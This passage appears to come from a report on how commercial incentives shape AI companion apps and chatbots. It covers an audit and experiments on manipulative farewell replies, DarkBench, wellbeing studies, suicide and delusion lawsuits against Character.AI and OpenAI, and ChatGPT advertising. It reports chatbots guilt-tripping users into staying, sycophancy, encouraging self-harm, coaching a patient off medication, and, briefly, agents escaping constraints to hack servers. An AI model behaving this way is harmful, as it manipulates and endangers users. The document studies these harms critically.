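The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. In the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Most often, the chatbot complained that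 the user was leaving too soon. Others said they would suffer, pressed the user for an answer, or hinted that they had something more to tell the user. In 13 percent of the manipulative replies, the chatbot described physically holding the user back or implied that the user needed its permission to leave.

Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. It sold no premium extras and is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as support for their view that a company's aims shape its app's behavior. One app is weak evidence for that view, but Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

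The audit shows that the products have this feature, but not that anyone chose it. The clingy replies could have come from training data, which includes fiction and conversations in which people beg each other to stay, or from users, who write many of Character.AI's characters. By the three tests set out earlier, a safer design was clearly available. Only internal records could show whether a company chose or kept the clingy replies because they held users longer.

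An experiment with 1,161 adults tested how manipulative replies to a farewell affect use. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these six replies, with the neutral one worded slightly more coolly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

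| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies increased use, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. The paper's headline figure is a rise of up to 14 times, but the largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, or 82 extra seconds. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say produced that increase by making people curious. The other replies drew extra messages partly by making people angry.

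The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75 percent, the user again said they were leaving, and in 43 percent the user answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. An engagement metric based on the number of messages would count all these replies as interest in the product. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so this tactic does not depend on a long relationship.

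The last column of the table suggests which tactics would survive in a market. People who read the needy reply or the one that described grabbing an arm were much more inclined to quit, but the hint had no detectable effect of this kind. A company that tracked both use and cancellations would drop the crude replies and keep the subtle one, much as OpenAI withdrew only the most obvious flattery in GPT-4o.

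The experiment is good evidence of an effect on use, but weaker evidence about daily life. Participants were paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave. The researchers measured only a few minutes after one conversation. They did not test whether people came back the next day or felt worse, so the experiment provides no evidence about wellbeing.

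### Friendly replies from general-purpose models

Ordinary assistants can also present themselves as friends. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative behavior. The researchers wrote the prompts with a language model's help, put each one to each model once, and had three language models judge the answers. One category, "user retention", covered attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. The judges found it in 77 percent of answers to the prompts for that category, with rates ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B.

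DarkBench involved no real users and did not test whether friendly answers kept anyone talking, so the category's name overstates what was measured. The prompts also invited the behavior, so the 77 percent rate shows how readily the models responded that way when prompted, and the rate in normal use could be far lower. DarkBench provides evidence of a design feature, or at least of a tendency in the underlying models, but not of an effect on use or wellbeing.

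Kran and colleagues' test also has limits as a measure of design. They say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but answers to prompts cannot show what a developer intended. They tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their consumer apps, and they point out that apps with push notifications might nag users in ways their test would miss. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the assistants of 2026. Still, models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that training choices affect the behavior and that a company could choose to reduce it.

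### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the first large experiment on wellbeing, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI had introduced a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, and some early testers told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That fall, the researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different types of conversation, had them use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and collected more than 300,000 messages.

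The October 2025 revision of their paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. OpenAI and MIT also analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that, across this research, the heaviest users had more emotional conversations, which sometimes included pet names.

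Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but people decided for themselves how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely by crowding out friends, loneliness may lead people to use the chatbot heavily, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use.

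Heavy users of a companion app can be lonelier than light users even if the app has no effect on anyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely before they open the app, and half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the rest. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 are lonely, or 56 percent. Of the 820 light users, 100 are lonely, or 12 percent. Heavy users are therefore more than four times as likely to be lonely. Measuring loneliness at the start would show that the lonely people were already lonely, but it would not account for later events, such as a divorce in the second week, that could increase both loneliness and use of the app.

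According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, the trial's authors acknowledge that it also had no group that went without ChatGPT. Without such a group, researchers can't separate the chatbot's effect from, say, a seasonal change in mood over the four weeks.

These doubts affected decisions inside OpenAI. The study gave safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The skeptics were right that the study had not shown heavy use to be harmful. But a break reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so a company can reasonably try one on weaker evidence than it would need to limit use.

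Critics of companion apps worry most about chatbots that seek a personal relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a later experiment in which researchers adjusted models internally to seek or avoid such a relationship. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). They improved people's mood at the time by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions.

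This result counts against the idea that a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot harms the average user within a month, but it gives little support to claims of a lasting benefit. Longer studies suggest harm, but their participants chose how much to use chatbots. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. Higher chatbot use predicted slightly more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more chatbot use to a similar degree. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

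*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest follow-up of companion users, surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and reduced contact with other people appeared to account for the link. But only 439 people, or 37 percent, answered the second survey, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, which helps only if their model of who drops out is about right. If, for example, people who were happy with their companions were less likely to answer, the sample would look worse off than the app's users as a whole.

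The experiments also provide little evidence about rare cases. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users would show these signs, but a trial of 981 people would include only one or two such users on average. The average effect could be near zero even if chatbots seriously harmed a group of that size.

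### Comfort and the case for adult choice

Some studies find that companion chatbots help their users. In earlier work, De Freitas and other colleagues had 314 people talk with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week, and concluded that these conversations can relieve loneliness because users feel heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a similar conclusion about a commercial app. Kran and colleagues count false claims to be human as a manipulative pattern, but they also cite a 2024 study in which humanlike chatbots reduced loneliness and eased suicidal thoughts.

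The apparent benefit depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In another University of British Columbia experiment described by 404 Media, 300 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted another student and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups. The chatbot ran on a small OpenAI model inside the chat service Discord, so a companion with a lasting character and a long memory might do better. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, agrees that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot but doubts that the feeling lasts.

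The argument for adult choice is most persuasive for people who have no one to text. Someone who is housebound or recently widowed may prefer a companion chatbot to an evening alone, and adults already spend money and whole weekends on romance novels and online games without asking permission. Taking a companion away can also hurt users. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues.

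The argument is stronger as a defense of a user's decision to have a companion than of a design that works against the user's decision to leave. Most of the people who kept talking to Jessie after a manipulative reply said again that they were leaving. A defender of the apps could fairly say that anyone can close the window and that 82 seconds is a small imposition for a single goodbye, but a daily user says goodbye hundreds of times a year. If a company tuned the replies to keep users talking, users would also need to know that to make an informed choice. The argument is also about adults, so it does not settle what companies may offer to children.

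### Limits on minors and the FTC inquiry

Character.AI made the most drastic change when, while facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, it barred users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots (dpa-AFX, *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company withdrew its main product from minors rather than trying to build a safer companion for them. The ban protects only minors whose age the company detects, and it leaves the design for adults unchanged. Character.AI has also shifted its focus toward microdramas, which are very short serialized videos (TheWrap, *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*, 2026).

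ChatGPT now encourages breaks during long sessions, an idea OpenAI's researchers had dropped. But by November 2025 the company was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adults, which would end the ban that followed the Replika dispute. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganization. The company, once valued at $1 billion, listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It is unclear from his explanation how much revenue the company lost by turning minors away. The lawsuits did make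 some of the alleged harm to users costly for the company, but only after years of growth.

Disney has offered 20 million dollars for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and Character.AI says it may close the service if no sale goes through. Users who spent years building characters fear losing them. The company's privacy policy also allows it to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale. The blogger Markus Brinsa says in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered 10 million dollars for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories, but the news reports on the filing mention only Disney's offer.

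The US federal response to companion chatbots began on September 11, 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced an inquiry into their effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry covers Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC wanted to know what the companies do to reduce harm, limit use by minors and comply with the federal rule on children's privacy online, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* (2026). California and China have since adopted rules for companion chatbots.

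It is unclear whether the inquiry has led to any findings. On January 13, 2026, Lawrence Cody, a lawyer at the firm that represented the plaintiff in *Garcia*, asked the FTC for the inquiry's records of internal assessments of harm to children, consultations with mental health experts and communications with the companies. Law Street Media suggests that such records could help plaintiffs argue that safer designs were available and that companies knew of the danger.

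On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) links it to increasingly autonomous systems rather than to companionship, and reports that some of these systems had tried to hack outside websites. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations in that investigation.

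## Lawsuits over suicides and delusions linked to chatbots

In October 2024, almost a year before the FTC opened its inquiry into companion chatbots, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Since August 2025, many other families and several states have sued OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that the companies designed chatbots to hold people's attention and that this design contributed to deaths, delusions or violence. Both companies have contested the claims. The main rulings so far have settled which claims may proceed and in which court, but the central allegations remain unproven.

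### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia alleged that the app drew her son into emotional and sexual conversations with its characters, and that the company made those characters seem human and offered them to minors without adequate safeguards. She also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

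Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its characters' words as speech and that product liability law does not cover them. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold so early in the case that the model's output was speech, which left Character.AI free to raise the argument again with more evidence.

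Conway also kept the other defendants in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization whose lawyers represented Garcia, the judge found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the product's dangers. She kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement. If other courts follow her, companies that fund or supply a chatbot maker will have a financial reason to ask how safe its product is.

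In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, without disclosing the terms. A settlement produces no findings of fact, so Conway's ruling is useful to later plaintiffs mainly as an example of how a judge may treat a chatbot before trial.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT also sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line.

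The public defender Eliza Orlins reported the family's figures in a sharply critical commentary, *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. The parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The 1,275 mentions are hard to interpret because they presumably include referrals to crisis lines as well as harmful replies. The flags matter more because they suggest that OpenAI's software had detected the danger. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress at the time. If both accounts are accurate, software scored Adam's messages but nobody at the company used the scores to find people in danger.

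The family also says that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of content that ChatGPT must not engage with. Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to a few hundred a day in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. This timing fits the family's account, but the same increases might also have occurred if Adam's depression was worsening for other reasons.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything caused the death, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had contributed, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which cites NBC News. According to Orlins, OpenAI said that Adam was under 18 and had no parental consent, that he had evaded its safeguards by giving false reasons for his questions, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources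 more than 100 times.

The argument about age looks weak, because a manufacturer generally has to plan for misuse it can foresee, and millions of teenagers use ChatGPT. The referrals could help OpenAI by showing that a safeguard operated many times, or help the Raines by suggesting that the system kept detecting a crisis and then continued the conversation. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations.

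The case is still pending. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with 11 other suits in a coordinated proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one judge could handle their common issues. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Murphy paused all 12 cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. He based his decision on efficiency and did not assess whether the claims were sound.

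### Later suits by users and families

Seven of the other suits date from November 2025. Batt and Dinçer (2025) wrote in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that these could be the start of a mass tort, a large set of injury claims over one product. Both work for Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the cases. Four of the suits concern suicides, and three concern delusions that allegedly led to psychiatric hospital care. In one of the suicide cases, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

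Two further suits concern one man's conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's suit because her estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, as reported in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused her death by encouraging harm to others without having caused his by encouraging self-harm, or the reverse.

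That month another judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked. His former girlfriend alleged that the chatbot had fueled his delusions about her and helped him harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary, but it shows a court can act on a product in use within days, whereas a damages claim may take years.

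Plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, four from private individuals and one from a mother who proposed a class action over the collection of children's data. Among the private plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, though prosecutors had dropped their case against her for lack of evidence.

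The fourth private suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness, that he began by asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy, and that over three months it led him to see life as suffering. They allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI was offering parents such alerts by late 2025, so a central question in the case may be whether parents should have to set them up.

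When the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued later that October, OpenAI noted that she had used GPT-4o, which it had since withdrawn from ChatGPT. The Habib case weakens that reply because Mathias Habib died more than two months after the withdrawal. Withdrawing a model also does not settle whether it was defective when people were using it.

### The states' consumer protection suits

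Florida was the first state to sue, on June 1, 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and profit ahead of safety while assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe. LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* describes one of the complaint's six themes as "commercial exploitation through sycophancy". Florida cites a Washington Post review of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio may reflect a design that favors agreement, but people also ask many questions to which the right answer is yes. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and age-detection tools, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*.

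Eight states followed with lawsuits in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints share much of the same text, but each state sued separately in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix say the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states treat the chatbot's sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement.

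These suits avoid some of the difficulties the families face. A state that sues over deception has to show that a company misled consumers about its product, but it often doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The cases therefore depend more on what OpenAI promised and knew. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states did not wait for federal rules on AI.

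The states have also combined commercialization risks with risks usually handled under frontier-model governance. In September 2026 Uthmeier asked the court for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT in Florida. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that he cited both harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into outside servers. Iowa included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A claim that a company wrongly called its product safe can cover both a flattering chatbot and an agent that hacks a website, although the two problems have different causes and need different safeguards.

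### From a chatbot's design to legal liability

Most of the families rely on product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. Plaintiffs usually claim both strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took care, and negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. They often also claim that the company failed to warn of dangers it knew about.

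Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable to readers who fell ill after relying on its guide to wild mushrooms, because the information in a book is not a product. In suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has similarly argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

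Plaintiffs reply that their complaint is about a machine's features, not the contents of a book. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding listed the alleged defects as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and constant availability. Some California judges let such a claim past the first stage easily. *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a tentative ruling on the Uber app, accepted the plaintiffs' statement that an app is a product as enough for now and left the proof for later. Rulings by trial judges do not bind other courts.

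If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must next show that its design is defective, and California has two tests for this. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). An ordinary consumer probably expects a homework tool not to encourage suicide. Under the second, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

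A safer alternative design is another version of a product that would have reduced the danger without adding too much expense or losing too much usefulness. The Wan family gives an unusually specific example. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping Bowen Wan's seizure medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI's Model Spec made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users could not override, but gave its guidance on medical advice less force. The family's lawyers wrote, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

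The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked, because models do not always follow their rules and copied text may be easier to recognize than dangerous advice. A ban on all guidance about prescriptions would also block useful safety advice. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and some of them need to know not to stop a drug suddenly.

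Automatic detection of suicidal users involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are at risk, and a detector correctly flags 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people who are at risk and 8 million who are not, so only 12 percent of its flags would be correct. That would be a poor basis for calling the police, but it may be good enough for ending a conversation about suicide methods or showing a crisis number, which would do little harm to a wrongly flagged user.

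An alternative must also have been available at the time. GPT-5, which outside psychiatrists found better at detecting mental health problems, came out four months after Adam Raine died. Its release shows that OpenAI could build a safer model soon afterward, but not that it had one ready that spring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, well before OpenAI's flattering update, may help plaintiffs more.

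The free-speech defense could defeat a claim even if a chatbot is a product. The First Amendment limits damages for harm caused by speech, and it also protects people's right to receive information. If a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, a court could not easily hold a company liable for their content. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

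Conway's distinction between design and ideas works well for memory, notifications and age checks, which a court can judge without reading any particular answer. It works less well for sycophancy, which exists only in the wording of answers. The plaintiffs' best reply may be that they object to training that rewarded agreement regardless of topic, not to an opinion OpenAI wanted to express.

Finally, the plaintiff has to prove that the defect caused the harm. In California, the defect must have been a substantial factor, though not necessarily the only one. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not liable, so families have to show that the design helped cause it and that the company could have foreseen this. The plaintiff does not have to prove a profit motive, so a harm could lead to liability without meeting the three tests for a commercialization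 risk. This could happen if a careless engineer left out a safeguard that would have cost the company nothing.

### What OpenAI's estimates can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
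|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI estimated the shares from a sample of conversations, and small errors matter when a condition is rare. If its method wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of users, those errors would account for 160,000 of the 560,000. The method would also miss people who never mention their symptoms to a chatbot.

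Even an exact count of cases would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because its 800 million users would include many people with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts anyway, and some of them would talk to it about their condition. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, according to some studies, 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. Five percent of ChatGPT's users would be 40 million people. Many of the cases may therefore have occurred anyway, but many users may also be vulnerable, since the same professionals worry that constant validation is most dangerous for people prone to delusions.

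Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Individual cases can show how harm might happen, especially when a chat log records a delusion growing as the chatbot agrees with it, but not how often it happens, because reporters look for people in crisis and don't collect a matching sample of users who were talked out of a crisis.

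To estimate a chatbot's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They could compare new psychiatric admissions among ChatGPT users who had no earlier diagnosis with those among similar people who do not use it. Suppose they found 100 admissions a year per million users and 40 per million in the comparison group. If the groups were otherwise alike, the chatbot would account for 60 of the 100 admissions, and a typical plaintiff could say that it was more likely than not the cause. If the comparison group had 70 admissions per million, the chatbot would still be causing 30 per million users, but no plaintiff could show from the statistics alone that it was more likely than not the cause of theirs. They would need other evidence, such as medical history and the chat log.

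A randomized trial would better address the problem that troubled people may seek out chatbots. Researchers could not ethically assign people to a version they believed to be dangerous, but they could give a new safeguard to half of users first and compare the two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.105 percent of users, the trial would need about 112,000 people in each group. That is far more than the 981 people in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, but a small number for a company with 800 million users. If OpenAI had also measured signs of crisis in its A/B tests before the April 2025 update, it might have learned something about the update's harms as well as its popularity.

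### Evidence about commercial decisions

Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's commercial choices, including the "Code Orange" message, comes from journalism rather than documents OpenAI handed over in these lawsuits. The pause in the coordinated cases delayed formal disputes over discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents.

In his complaint, Uthmeier cites an April 2026 New Yorker investigation and testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to argue that Altman repeatedly chose speed over safety and overruled safety staff. If true, this would support the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger, but it would not show that any particular decision led to a particular user's death.

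To make that connection, the Raines would need records showing how the versions OpenAI considered releasing handled long conversations about suicide, and why it chose the one Adam used. If OpenAI rejected a safer version because it tested worse on daily use, the commercial cause would be clear. The family would still have to persuade a jury that the safer version would probably have changed what happened to Adam. The Wans would have to show that a firm rule against medication advice would have held over weeks of conversation and that their daughter would have kept taking her medicine. Florida and the other eight states have to prove that OpenAI's assurances of safety were misleading when it made them.

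## Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and was selling them in 89 countries by late October, the month the eight states sued the company. Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has refused to put ads in its chatbot, Claude.

### How ads entered ChatGPT

A few weeks before the test, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would never sell users' data to them. It also said it would always offer a way to avoid ads, would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

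The test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can also switch ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors or in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

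Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for dinner party recipes. The model writes its answer, and a separate system looks for an ad to place below it, perhaps for a grocery delivery service. The system uses the topic and purpose of the conversation, the text of each ad, and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of the conversations where their products may be relevant. Unless the user has turned personalization off, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. If several ads fit, it ranks them by relevance and how much each advertiser has bid. By default, the model cannot see the ad below its answer.

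Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and can also have the system look for users likely to take an action such as buying something. An OpenAI help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, recommends a starting bid of 3 to 5 dollars a click. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand views fell from 60 to 25 dollars within weeks.

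ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October 21, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, although one analyst estimated that only about 60,000 were active early that month.

OpenAI's latest figure for annualized ad revenue is 3 billion dollars, but it is based on multiplying the revenue from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days for online shopping. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she did not want to oversell the figure. Less than a month earlier, annualized ad revenue had reached 2 billion dollars, about 4 percent of the company's total revenue.

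### What happens to the conversations

OpenAI's privacy promise limits what advertisers receive but still allows OpenAI to use conversations to choose ads. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but they may still learn something when a user clicks. For example, a lender that has asked to appear in conversations about credit card debt can guess why a visitor arrived through its ChatGPT ad. The guess may be wrong, because such requests do not guarantee where an ad will run.

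Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. By August OpenAI was offering a "Pixel", a piece of code that advertisers put on their websites to report what visitors do there, and "custom audiences", which usually means groups that an advertiser defines from its own customer records. Both tools can add to what OpenAI knows about its users' shopping without breaking its promise to keep chats from advertisers.

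Users who turn personalization off still see ads, but the system can use only the current conversation and basic details such as language and general location to choose them. That conversation can still reveal a lot, since people tell a chatbot about their budget, plans and reasons in a way they rarely would in a search box.

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's text and voice chats with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see elsewhere on its platforms in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots on Instagram. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month at the time of the announcement.

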